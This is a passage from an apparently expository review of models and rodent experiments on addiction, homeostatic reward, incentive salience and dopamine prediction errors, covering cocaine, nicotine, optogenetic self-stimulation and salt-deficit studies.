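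The model also covers actions taken before a need exists. In one experiment, animals received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and a distinctive cue preceded each injection. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response because warming up at the cue kept its temperature closer to normal after the ethanol. The agent thus acquires a form of drug tolerance through ordinary learning from reward.

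Digestion is slow, so an agent cannot wait for its deficit to shrink before it computes the reward. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates the reduction from taste and smell. They point to thirsty animals that learned to peck a key for water by mouth but not for water delivered straight into the stomach. A sweetener without calories would be attractive because its taste makes the agent overestimate the reduction. To explain why people overeat very palatable food, however, they add a bonus to the reward by hand, and this bonus does not depend on need. With a bonus of 20, a portion of 4 is worth +4 to an agent with no deficit, so it eats past its set point.

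Even without the bonus, the drive rule can make an agent want something that has never been rewarding. Suppose an agent has tasted salt only when it didn't need it, and received a reward of −16 each time. If it then becomes short of salt, a model-free agent will keep avoiding salt until it happens to taste it again. An agent that plans by predicting the salt and applying the drive rule to its current deficit of 10 will value the salt at +64 and seek it at once, provided it can tell from the remembered taste that salt will reduce the deficit. The innate drive rule already determined the value of salt in every bodily state, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution shaped both the rule and its set points.

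### A drug that moves the set point

Drugs did not exist when those set points evolved, so a homeostatic theory of addiction has to explain how people could come to need them. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) propose that each infusion of cocaine has two effects. It quickly raises an internal variable, which then falls as the body eliminates the drug. It also slightly raises that variable's set point, which falls slowly during abstinence.

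Suppose the set point is 10 and the variable is 0 without the drug. Ignoring elimination, the first dose of 4 gives a reward of 64, the second 32 and the third nothing. If heavy use raises the set point to 15, successive doses give rewards of 104, 72, 40 and 8, so the agent takes four doses instead of two. Being without the drug is also worse, because drive in that state has risen from 100 to 225.

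The model is mainly meant to explain escalation. Rats that can give themselves cocaine for one hour a day take a low and stable amount, while rats with six hours a day take more and more, until their intake is 200% higher than that of the others. In the simulations, the set point has time to recover in the 23 hours after a short session but not in the 18 hours after a long one. Intake then rises because the body eliminates more cocaine per hour at a higher level, so the agent needs more infusions to maintain that level. With three hours of access, the daily rise and the nightly recovery cancel out, so Keramati and colleagues predict that a rat's intake would stay where it was, whether low or escalated.

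The same mechanism produces persistence after punishment. When experimenters paired infusions with electric shocks, both groups of rats sharply reduced their intake. Once the shocks stopped, the rats with a history of long access returned to their old rate within a 45-minute session, while intake in the other group was still low after three sessions. In the model, the agent with the higher set point still needs the drug enough to try the lever occasionally, so it learns that the shocks have stopped, which the agent with the lower set point may never do.

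Many theories could accommodate these results after the fact, so a test that Keramati and colleagues ran themselves provides stronger evidence. Older regulatory models assume that a rat takes a dose as soon as its drug level drops below a threshold, whereas in the homeostatic model it waits until the deficit exceeds half a dose. The models' predictions differ when the dose is cut without warning to an eighth of its size. The older models predict that the rat will switch to pressing at a faster, steady rate. The homeostatic model predicts that it will first take several doses in quick succession, because it has let its level fall far enough for a large dose and one small dose does not make up the deficit. In 21 rats, the first two intervals after the change were shorter than the later ones, as the homeostatic model predicts.

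Keramati and colleagues also argue that the rats were planning. A model-free agent would keep pressing after it had reached the set point, because pressing had just been rewarding, and once it stopped, it would not start again until long after its drug level had fallen. Real rats space their infusions regularly, even after escalation. This argument counts against slow updating of stored values, but it doesn't rule out a habit triggered each time by an internal cue, such as a falling drug level.

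The model's largest difficulty is explaining the first dose. An agent at its set point gets no benefit from cocaine, so the model can explain addiction only in those who already had a deficit. Keramati and colleagues accept this and see it as a reason why only some people are vulnerable. But most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough, so the model implies that most of them have the deficit. The proposed cause is life in a bare cage, and rats in richer surroundings do tend to take less of a drug. The best candidate for the internal variable is the effect of dopamine on certain neurons in the ventral striatum, but nobody has measured the deficit independently, so the only sign that a rat is below its set point is that it takes the drug.

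In this model, the innate rule for computing reward doesn't change. The lasting need comes from the drift of the set point, which the modellers added to account for escalation. Unlike the inflated value in Redish's model, this need leads to real planning for a represented outcome, since the agent predicts the dose and works out how much it will reduce the deficit.

### 'Wanting', 'liking' and the factor κ

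Besides need and pleasure, the agent's state might change 'wanting', or incentive salience, which is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and behaviour. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish this from 'liking', the pleasure of a reward when it arrives. They use quotation marks to separate 'wanting' from ordinary wanting, which is based on what a person expects to be good. Researchers measure 'liking' in rats, as in human infants, by facial reactions. A sweet taste makes them lick their lips and a bitter one makes them gape. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum never ate voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for 'wanting' but not for 'liking'.

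In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), 'wanting' combines what an animal has learned about a cue with the state it is in when it meets the cue. The state enters as a positive number, κ (kappa). In the multiplicative form of the model:

incentive value of a cue = κ × reward tied to the cue + discount factor × learned value of what follows

When κ is 1, 'wanting' equals the ordinary learned value. Hunger raises κ for food cues above 1, and fullness lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt does not increase the pull of sugar. The learned values stay the same, so 'wanting' can change instantly and change back.

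Zhang and colleagues tested this in rats that had learned a sequence of two cues followed by sugar. Suppose the sugar is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The early cue then has a value of 0.9 and the late cue 1. If amphetamine raises κ to 2, the late cue's value rises to 2, and the early cue's stays at 0.9 because no sugar comes directly with it. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives output from the ventral striatum, normally responded most to the early cue. After amphetamine, or some weeks after repeated doses, their responses shifted towards the late cue. This happened on the first presentations, before the rats had tasted sugar in the new state, so they could not have relearned the sugar's value. The interpretation assumes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, that the early cue is the most informative and the late cue the most 'wanted'.

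Multiplying by a positive number can't change a sign. If a cue for very salty water has a learned value of −1.3, a κ of 5 makes it −6.5. But rats that lack salt are drawn to such a cue, so Zhang and colleagues introduced an additive form for these cases:

incentive value = learned reward + log κ

The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, which brings the cue's value to +0.31. The value turns positive once log κ exceeds 1.3, or κ exceeds about 3.7. Allowing κ to be negative in the multiplicative form would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the ranking too. Three solutions worth −1, −2 and −3 would become worth 1, 2 and 3, so the most disgusting would become the best. Adding 4 to each original value gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the order.

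To choose between the two forms, the modeller has to know beforehand whether the sign of the reward will flip. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) removes this choice by letting a single stimulus serve or harm several needs. Salty water supplies salt, but very salty water could also raise the salt in the blood too far. The model multiplies the value of each attribute by its own κ and adds the products. In the paper's example, the moderate solution is worth 0.5 × κ, where κ is the need for salt, and the strong solution is worth 1 × κ − 2.

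| Need for salt (κ) | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 5 | +2.5 | +3 |

Multiplication alone is enough to turn the strong solution from repellent to attractive as the need grows. Above a κ of 4, however, the agent prefers the strong solution to the moderate one, a reversal that Smith and Read say does not appear in the data. They add that such an extreme need is probably beyond what a living body can reach. They may be right, but the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tied them to a measured level of salt in the blood.

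The κ models and the homeostatic model overlap. In the worked example, a very small dose gives a reward of about 2 × deficit × dose, so the deficit acts as a multiplier much as κ does. The models differ when the need is in the future. Keramati and Gutkin object that κ reflects the body's present state, so it can't explain why an animal at normal temperature warms itself when a cue predicts cold. Zhang and colleagues assume that planning and habit operate alongside κ, and do not offer it as a complete account of motivation.

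How far κ can create a want depends on the form. In the multiplicative form, a cue with a learned reward of 0 stays at 0 however large κ becomes, so κ can only intensify a want the animal has already learned. In the additive form, a large κ makes even a neutral cue attractive, so the animal must have some link between the cue and the relevant need, or everything would become attractive at once. Smith and Read build in this link by having their agent represent salty water as a source of salt. Neither model derives κ. The modeller sets it to represent hunger, lack of salt or the effects of a drug.

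### Incentive sensitization and its critics

Robinson and Berridge's 1993 theory of addiction implies that drugs can raise κ for years. According to the theory, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the brain's dopamine system overreact in vulnerable people, a change known as sensitization that lasts long after drug use stops. They also propose that dopamine produces 'wanting' rather than 'liking', so drug cues can trigger a stronger and stronger urge in someone who enjoys the drug no more than before.

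The stored value of the drug can be accurate, unlike in Redish's model. A man who has stopped drinking may correctly remember that his last years of drinking were miserable, expect no pleasure from a drink, and still feel a strong urge when he passes his old bar. The urge comes in bursts because it depends on cues, and stress or excitement can strengthen it.

After thirty years, Robinson and Berridge judge that the evidence has strengthened the theory's basic claims. They are assessing their own work, but they also address the main criticisms. One is that rats do not show sensitization when they can take cocaine for six hours a day, the schedule that looks most like addiction. They reply that tolerance hides sensitization at first, and that it appears when researchers test the rats thirty days after the last dose. They add that people more often take cocaine in binges, and that rats on a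 binge schedule show stronger sensitization than rats with continuous access.

Because of this timing, the theory and the homeostatic model of cocaine make different predictions about abstinence. If the set point drifts back, the animal should need the drug less each week, while sensitization should persist or become easier to see. Each prediction has partial support. In the weeks after rats lose access to cocaine, their response to drug cues grows, but Keramati and colleagues note that the amount rats take when they regain access declines over a similar period. How much an animal takes and how strongly it wants to get the drug may therefore depend on different processes.

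Other critics say that people with addictions have too little dopamine activity, and cite brain scans that show fewer D2 dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge answer that the loss may result from heavy use, that some studies do not find it, and that many of the same people show heightened brain responses to drug cues. When studies fail to find a heightened response, Robinson and Berridge suggest that the laboratory may suppress it, just as flight attendants who smoke feel little craving until the plane is about to land. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that people released more dopamine in response to cocaine when they prepared it with their own equipment. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because any negative result can be attributed to the setting.

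Some critics have also objected that people with addictions often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree, but their theory requires only that 'wanting' grows out of proportion to 'liking'. They accept part of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure declining. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

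Robinson and Berridge accept that withdrawal, social pressure and weak self-control also contribute to drug use, and that other brain chemicals interact with dopamine. They no longer confine sensitization to drugs. Dopamine medication for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive gambling, for instance, and they suspect that some people become sensitized to gambling or food without any drug.

The theory explains how 'wanting' can increase without a matching increase in pleasure, but it is less clear whether it explains 'wanting' something that was never good at all. Robinson and Berridge cite an experiment in which rats kept returning to a rod that gave them shocks, after experimenters had paired the rod with stimulation of the amygdala, a region that helps to direct 'wanting'. The multiplicative form of κ, which Zhang and colleagues use for drugs, would make a painful rod more repellent.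 The rod would become attractive only under the additive form, or if stimulation attached 'wanting' directly to an object in some other way.

### Set points for goals beyond the body

Most human goals do not obviously serve a bodily need. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield ask where an animal's reward function comes from. They call this problem the reward paradox, because nature provides sensations but not rewards. They consider incentive salience an incomplete answer because it does not specify how the brain represents internal state or how an animal chooses which appetite to satisfy.

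Their proposal extends the homeostatic model. As people learn, they form new set points for things like financial security, professional status or moral worth, and then act to close the gap between their current state and those set points. Someone who decides to run a marathon acquires a target distance, and each longer training run becomes rewarding because it reduces the shortfall. This would explain why people work hard to solve puzzles or climb mountains when doing so brings no other benefit. As in one of the proposals Haas describes, the goal generates the reward.

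Once an agent of this kind had a set point for an outcome, it could pursue it even if the outcome had never been rewarding. But the drive formula takes the set point as given, so it can't explain why someone who has never run would start wanting to finish a marathon. It only determines how rewarding each training run will be once the person has that target.

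## Animal experiments on drugs and dopamine

Redish's model predicts that drugs will not show blocking, because a dose always produces a positive prediction error. Theories in which drugs change need or 'wanting' do not need this assumption, so testing it helps distinguish the theories.

### Blocking with cocaine and nicotine

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested the prediction in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (2007). Rats received cocaine with a tone for five sessions, then with the tone and a light for five more. The rats could then make a new response that produced only the light. Rats will usually work for a cue they associate with a drug, but the rats that had started with the tone alone did not learn to work for the light. The tone had blocked them from associating the light with cocaine, just as a cue for food would have blocked learning about a second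 cue.

Redish's model also implies that a dose smaller than expected should still raise the drug's value. Marks and others tested this in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (2010) and found that rats can learn that the dose is smaller. Like the earlier result, this counts against a prediction error that never goes away.

The best evidence on the other side comes from nicotine. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, trained 134 rats with either food pellets or nicotine infusions. For ten sessions, half the groups received a first cue together with the reward, while the others received the cue and the reward at separate times. For four more sessions, every rat received a second cue with the reward, and the pretrained rats also still received the first cue. The rats could then press one lever that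 briefly switched on a cue and another that did nothing. A score of 0.5 means they pressed both levers equally.

| Reward | First cue came with reward? | Rats | Share of presses for first cue | Share of presses for second cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | No | 26 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Food | Yes | 32 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | No | 34 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Nicotine | Yes | 29 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

With food, pretraining lowered the score for the second cue from 0.69 to 0.59, which is blocking. With nicotine, pretraining made no difference, and Jaffe and colleagues take this as support for Redish. But even without pretraining, the nicotine rats scored only 0.55 for the second cue, which is not reliably different from 0.5, so there was little learning for pretraining to block. Four sessions may have been too few for the rats to learn about the second cue with nicotine. The difference in blocking between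 food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The paper relies more on the pretrained nicotine rats that pressed most for the first cue. These seven rats scored 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second, a drop that was not significant. In eight comparable food rats, the score fell significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. With only seven rats, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance, and rats selected for pressing a lot for one cue may press a lot for any cue. These results therefore only weakly support the idea that the surge model is right about a minority of animals.

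### Adding dopamine to an expected reward

Drugs affect many brain systems at once, often for a long time, so these experiments cannot isolate the effects of dopamine. Researchers can isolate them with optogenetics, in which they use a virus to give selected neurons a light-sensitive channel, then make those neurons fire by shining light through a fibre implanted in the brain.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used this method in a blocking task. Rats first learned that a sound predicted sucrose, and then received the same sucrose after the sound and a visual cue together. In the second phase, the researchers also stimulated one group's dopamine neurons with a one-second train of light pulses whenever the sucrose arrived. One control group received the stimulation between trials instead. Another received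 the laser light when the sucrose arrived but lacked the gene that lets the neurons respond to light. When the visual cue later appeared alone, the rats whose neurons had been stimulated as the sucrose arrived spent more time at the sucrose port than either control group.

The effect was clear on the first of the three test trials, but the difference among the 28 rats was not quite significant when averaged over all three (p = 0.055). The rats received no sucrose during the test, so they may have been learning that the cue no longer led to it.

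Stimulation could also have restored learning by making the sucrose more rewarding, because a better reward than expected is a surprise. To check, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two flavours of sucrose that they liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which suggests that the stimulation acted as a prediction error rather than as extra reward.

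In another experiment, with 31 rats, the researchers replaced the expected sucrose with water. Control rats soon lost interest in the cue, but rats that received dopamine stimulation with the water responded nearly as much as before. The next day, without stimulation, these rats still reached the port sooner than the controls but spent no more time there. Dopamine can therefore slow the loss of a learned expectation when the reward gets worse. The floor on the error in Redish's model has the same effect, but more complete.

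### How cocaine can fail where a pulse succeeds

The extra dopamine came at different stages of the two experiments, so their results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose sucrose and cocaine each have a reward of 1, and the pulse and the cocaine surge each add 0.5 to the error. Steinberg's rats learned about the sound without the pulse, so the sound's value settled at 1. When the pulse began in the second phase, the error was 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the rats could learn about the new cue.

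Panlilio's rats had the surge from the beginning. If their brains could offset the surge by predicting it, the tone's value would have risen to 1.5. When the light was added, the error would have been 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the tone would have blocked learning about the light. With Redish's floor, the error would still have been 0.5. On this interpretation, dopamine does carry the error, but there is no floor.

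Measurements of dopamine release make this interpretation harder to accept. In *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, Keiflin and Janak (2015) compare the dopamine release caused by food and cocaine in the nucleus accumbens, which forms much of the ventral striatum. Cocaine, unlike food, still produces dopamine bursts after long training, and its effect is the same whether the rat or the experimenter delivers it. As Redish assumed, expectation doesn't seem to cancel these bursts.

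But the cocaine bursts start late, last a long time and do not coincide with any particular event. Blocking may therefore occur because scattered bursts do little to strengthen a cue that came before them. Steinberg's control rats, whose stimulation came between trials, did not learn about the visual cue either.

Jaffe and colleagues suggest that cocaine and nicotine differ because nicotine makes dopamine neurons fire in bursts, whereas cocaine causes dopamine to build up around the neurons, which inhibits their firing. They probably overstate this contrast, since Keiflin and Janak cite a study in which cocaine increased burst firing in awake rats.

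Researchers could distinguish cancellation from poor timing by giving rats a well-timed pulse with the reward from the first phase onwards. If the brain can learn to offset the pulse, the first cue should block the second; otherwise, the rats should learn about both.

The surge may also change with use. Excitatory connections to rats' dopamine neurons stay stronger for at least three months after the rats have taken cocaine, but for only a week after they have worked for food. Keiflin and Janak suggest that this could make drugs and their cues produce larger and larger prediction errors, so the drug's value would grow at an increasing rate rather than by the fixed step in Redish's model. The stronger connections are usually cited as evidence for sensitized 'wanting', and they do not settle which account is right.

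### Mice that stimulate their own dopamine neurons

If a dopamine surge is enough to cause addiction, animals should become addicted to the surge alone. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) let 43 mice press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light. Each reward was 30 short bursts of light pulses, starting five seconds after the press to imitate the delay of an injected drug. A separate flashing light accompanied each reward. The mice could earn up to 80 rewards in a two-hour session, and within 12 days they were earning all 80 in under an hour. After a month without access, mice pressed the lever vigorously even though it now produced only the flashing light.

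The researchers then paired every third reward with a mild electric shock that was strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sucrose. Some mice cut their self-stimulation by more than 80%, others by less than 20%, and only one fell in between. When Pascoli and colleagues repeated the test with cocaine, 5 of 22 mice persisted and 17 nearly stopped.

The mice that later persisted had worked about as hard for the stimulation beforehand as the others, giving up at about the same point when the number of presses required for each reward kept rising. They did press more during the five-second delay, when pressing had no effect, which may be a sign of impulsiveness. The mice that persisted also had more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and inhibiting this region reduced their persistence.

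A follow-up by Pascoli and others, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), traced the difference to the connections from this region to the dorsal striatum. Strengthening these connections made mice that had stopped under punishment start pressing again, and weakening them had the opposite effect on mice that had persisted. Dopamine stimulation therefore made every mouse work for more stimulation, but persistence under punishment also depended on a change in these connections that occurred in only some mice and has no equivalent in the surge models.

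These mice worked for stimulation that had no taste and met no obvious bodily need. They had never experienced it before the experiment and sought it only after receiving it. This resembles the version of Redish's model in which the drug's reward is 0 and the dopamine surge alone drives learning. It is less clear whether the mice represented the stimulation as an outcome, which a new goal would require.

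Other optogenetic experiments suggest that the answer depends on how the dopamine neurons are stimulated. According to *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, rats hardly worked for stimulation at 20 pulses a second, which resembles a natural prediction error, and cues paired with it gained no value. At 50 pulses a second, they worked hard for the stimulation and treated it as a specific reward. Pascoli's mice worked for pulses at the lower rate, but each reward consisted of many bursts, so the total amount or duration of stimulation may matter too.

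*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* raises a further problem for the surge models. In three experiments, researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events followed which, sometimes with no reward involved. The rats learned to associate the cues with whatever came next, even another worthless cue, but the cues did not gain value of their own. Steinberg's result can be interpreted the same way, since a rat may go to the port because the visual cue has become attractive or because it now expects sucrose. If dopamine mainly helps animals learn which events lead to others, a surge could help a rat plan how to get a drug without inflating the drug's value.

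### Drugs against other rewards

An animal that works hard for cocaine when nothing else is available may still prefer another reward when given a choice. In *Intense sweetness surpasses cocaine reward* (2007), Lenoir and others let rats choose between an infusion of cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Most of the rats (94%) preferred the saccharin. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating cocaine use reversed this preference.

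This is a problem for the original surge model, in which enough doses should eventually make the drug more valuable than any fixed natural reward. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reviews five years of such experiments and finds that even among the rats that had used the most cocaine, fewer than 15% kept choosing it. For most rats, cocaine was worth about as much as very weakly sweetened water.

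Other tests had made cocaine look far more valuable. In a common one, each reward requires more lever presses than the last, and researchers record the number of presses at which the rat gives up. Rats gave up at a higher number for cocaine than for sweet water. But cocaine is a stimulant, so a rat that has just taken several doses may press more because it is more active. When the researchers tested 23 more rats with a ten-minute pause after each reward, long enough for this effect to wear off, the number for cocaine fell to about the level for sweet water, which did not change.

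The pause removes a distortion, but it also rules out a binge, in which people take one dose while still under the influence of another. The choice experiments therefore show that most rats do not prefer cocaine when sober, but these rats might still prefer it during a binge.

Social contact also competes with drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Venniro and others offered rats a choice between a drug and access to another rat. The rats chose the other rat regardless of the dose, even when they had scored high on a measure of addiction. They did so less reliably if access was delayed or came with a shock. *Implication of Extracellular Signal-Regulated Kinase in the Expression of Natural Reward* cites a related result in mice. After learning to associate one compartment with cocaine, mice spent more time in another compartment if it contained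 an unfamiliar young mouse.

These experiments suggest that animals in standard laboratory cages take drugs partly because they lack alternatives, as the homeostatic model also predicts. The experiments don't rule out addiction in some animals. A small minority of rats keeps choosing cocaine, which is consistent with the fact that only some people who try a drug become addicted, although some of these rats may choose cocaine because they don't much like saccharin.

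### Habit and flexible drug seeking

*Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* applies the devaluation test for habit to 14 rats that had taken cocaine for almost six hours a day over several weeks. For seven rats, the researchers paired cocaine with a drug that causes nausea. They gave the other seven the same two drugs separately. After thirty days of abstinence, all the rats returned to the place where they had taken cocaine.

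At first, the rats that had learned to associate cocaine with sickness responded as much as the others, which suggests habit. When the cue that had signalled cocaine's availability appeared, they responded less than the others, which suggests that the cue made them think of the outcome. The same animals thus showed both habitual and goal-directed control in one test. However, each group had only seven rats, so the lack of a difference at the start is weak evidence of habit.

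Measurements of dopamine give the habit theory some support. In rats with limited experience of cocaine, a drug cue releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens but not in the dorsolateral striatum. Keiflin and Janak describe how, after prolonged use, the response shrinks in the nucleus accumbens and grows in the dorsolateral striatum. Everitt and Robbins proposed this shift, and it fits Keramati and Gutkin's hierarchy, but the measurements do not establish that it causes compulsive use.

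In *Are Cocaine-Seeking "Habits" Necessary for the Development of Addiction-Like Behavior in Rats?* (2018), Singer, Terry Robinson and others tested whether addiction-like behaviour can develop without habitual drug seeking. Rats had to solve a new puzzle every day to get cocaine, so no fixed response could become a habit. The rats still took more cocaine over time, worked harder for it and continued despite unpleasant consequences. After a period without the drug, cues made them seek it strongly again. These signs were strongest in a subset of the animals. Blocking dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens reduced their drug seeking, but blocking it in the dorsolateral striatum did not.

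The result fits Robinson's own theory, incentive sensitization. It is still strong evidence that habitual seeking is unnecessary, because a rat with only a stored response could not have solved the puzzles. Taking the cocaine could have become habitual once the rat had access to it. Together with the devaluation result, the study makes it plausible that some rats pursue cocaine as a goal even after long use.

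### Whether dopamine reports prediction error

The surge models all assume that dopamine carries the prediction error. The original recordings gave good but incomplete support for this. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons behaved as the theory predicted. Some dopamine neurons also respond to painful or striking events. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, by Jeong and others (2022), proposes that dopamine does not signal prediction error at all.

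Jeong and others suggest that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find its cause. Suppose a light comes on ten times, juice follows five times, and juice never comes without the light. An animal looking back from the juice would find that the light came first every time, even though the light leads to juice only half the time. In their model, ANCCR, the animal starts from this backward relation, and dopamine signals that an event is a likely cause of something that matters. The signal often resembles a prediction error, which would explain why earlier recordings fitted the standard theory.

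A later experiment by Qian and others tried to separate the two accounts by adding extra rewards. If five extra juice rewards arrive without the light, the light precedes 5 of 10 rewards instead of 5 of 5. The share is the same if a sound precedes the extra rewards, so on a simple backward count the sound should make no difference. An animal that looks forward compares what follows the light with what happens when there is no cue, so unannounced juice should weaken the light's effect more than juice announced by a sound. Qian and others found this pattern and concluded that animals look forward.

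*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward account by suggesting that animals may come to treat the two cues as alike, since both lead to juice. In the condition with the sound, some cue still precedes every juice, which could protect the link between light and juice. This explanation is plausible because psychologists have observed such generalisation in other tasks. But it adds an assumption to the theory, and researchers would need to measure the generalisation separately to know whether it accounts for the result.

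*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* challenges the standard models in a different way. Across many conditions, mice learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart, in proportion to the gap. A mouse that gets sixty rewards in an hour, one minute apart, learns a tenth as much from each as a mouse that gets six, ten minutes apart, so both learn the same amount in total. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that in ANCCR, this happens because the animal's memory of possible causes fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

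In Redish's model, learning depends on the number of doses, regardless of their spacing. But if drugs follow the same rule as the rewards in these experiments, a person who uses a drug occasionally for a year could learn as much about its cues as someone who uses it many times a day. Drugs may not follow that rule, because their effects can outlast the gap between doses.

Some researchers accept that dopamine signals errors but think these errors concern more than value. A 2025 review, *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, discusses evidence that dopamine also helps animals learn how events are connected. This view would undermine the surge models less than Jeong's proposal does, because a drug could still produce a false error. That error would distort what the animal believes about the drug and its cues, and might also distort how much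 it values them.

If Jeong and others are right, the surge models no longer explain how cocaine's effect on dopamine raises the drug's value. The homeostatic model can still explain why a dose is rewarding, since it defines reward by need and does not require dopamine to signal prediction error. The κ models can also still hold, because κ changes how strongly a cue attracts after learning, whatever signal the brain used to learn about it.

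## Animal experiments on wants that precede any reward

In the experiments on drugs and dopamine, animals sought cocaine, sugar or brain stimulation only after they had received it. Stored values can explain this seeking, whichever signal the brain uses to learn them. But rats can also develop a want overnight for something they have only ever found disgusting, which is harder to explain.

### A lever that predicted disgusting salt

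Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who proposed incentive sensitization with Berridge.) Rats usually refuse to drink anything so salty, so they squirted it into the rats' mouths through an implanted tube. Before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. Pressing the lever did nothing. A second lever on the opposite wall, paired with a different sound, came out before each squirt of sugar solution. Nothing followed a third lever.

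The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the brain's signals of severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in before.

The next day the levers came out again, at first without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the injection had not simply made them more active or made every lever attractive.

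The rats tasted the salt again only after this test. They now showed mostly 'liking' reactions to it, such as sticking out their tongues, which were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. Over 80% of the rats had already shown such reactions to the lever alone. Tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. That night the rats drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 ml in their normal state.

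The researchers then gave the rats free access to salt for five days, which restored their sodium, and tested them with the lever alone. The lever lost much of its attraction and some of the aversion returned, although the rats had not tasted the 9% solution in the meantime. The lever had most recently brought them something good, so a stored value should have kept it attractive. That experience may also explain why the aversion returned only in part.

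Suppose the salt has a reward of −1 in the normal state and +1 during a deficit, and training has brought the lever's stored value to −1. A model-free agent that ignored its bodily state would still avoid the lever at the start of the test, whereas the rats approached it at once. With a learning rate of 0.1, the lever's first appearance without salt would give an error of 0 − (−1) = 1 and raise the value to −0.9. Further appearances without salt would bring the value closer to 0 but never above it. If salt did follow the lever, the agent would have to taste it seven times before the value became positive.

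Twelve rats is a small sample, but the change was large and occurred in essentially all of them. Robinson and Berridge mention that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a lever as attractive. That could have made the change easier, but it does not explain why the change affected the salt lever and not the third one. Earlier researchers had found that rats short of sodium return to places where they once found salt, and drink almond or banana flavours they once tasted with it, but those rats might only have been trying to relieve their distress. The metal lever was not salty and pressing it had never delivered salt, so gnawing it suggests that the cue itself had become 'wanted'.

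Dopamine neurons also respond to salt according to need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its resting level. After the rats lost sodium, the same taste produced a larger peak than sugar had. The reward from salt therefore seems to change sign, but a rat could not learn anything about a lever from this change alone until it tasted the salt again.

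Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recent activity in neurons, in 21 other rats. Rats that saw the salt lever while they had a deficit had much more Fos in the ventral striatum and in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons than rats with a deficit alone. No group in the paper saw the lever without a deficit, so this comparison cannot show that the lever and the deficit were both necessary. Dayan and Berridge cite an earlier experiment that included the missing comparison in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014). In that experiment, neurons in the ventral pallidum fired more when a salt cue and a deficit came together than they did with either alone.

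Fullness has a similar effect on dopamine. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that when rats had eaten their fill, a food cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, without any new pairing of the cue with food. But food is a weaker test than salt because, as Dayan and Berridge point out, an animal that finishes a large meal has already tasted food when it was nearly full.

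### Thirsty rats that had to learn about sugar water

Rats do not always adjust so quickly. In the late 1980s Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with neither device delivering anything. Sugar solution quenches thirst and dry pellets do not, but the rats preferred the action that had produced the solution only if they had consumed both rewards while thirsty before the test. The others showed no preference.

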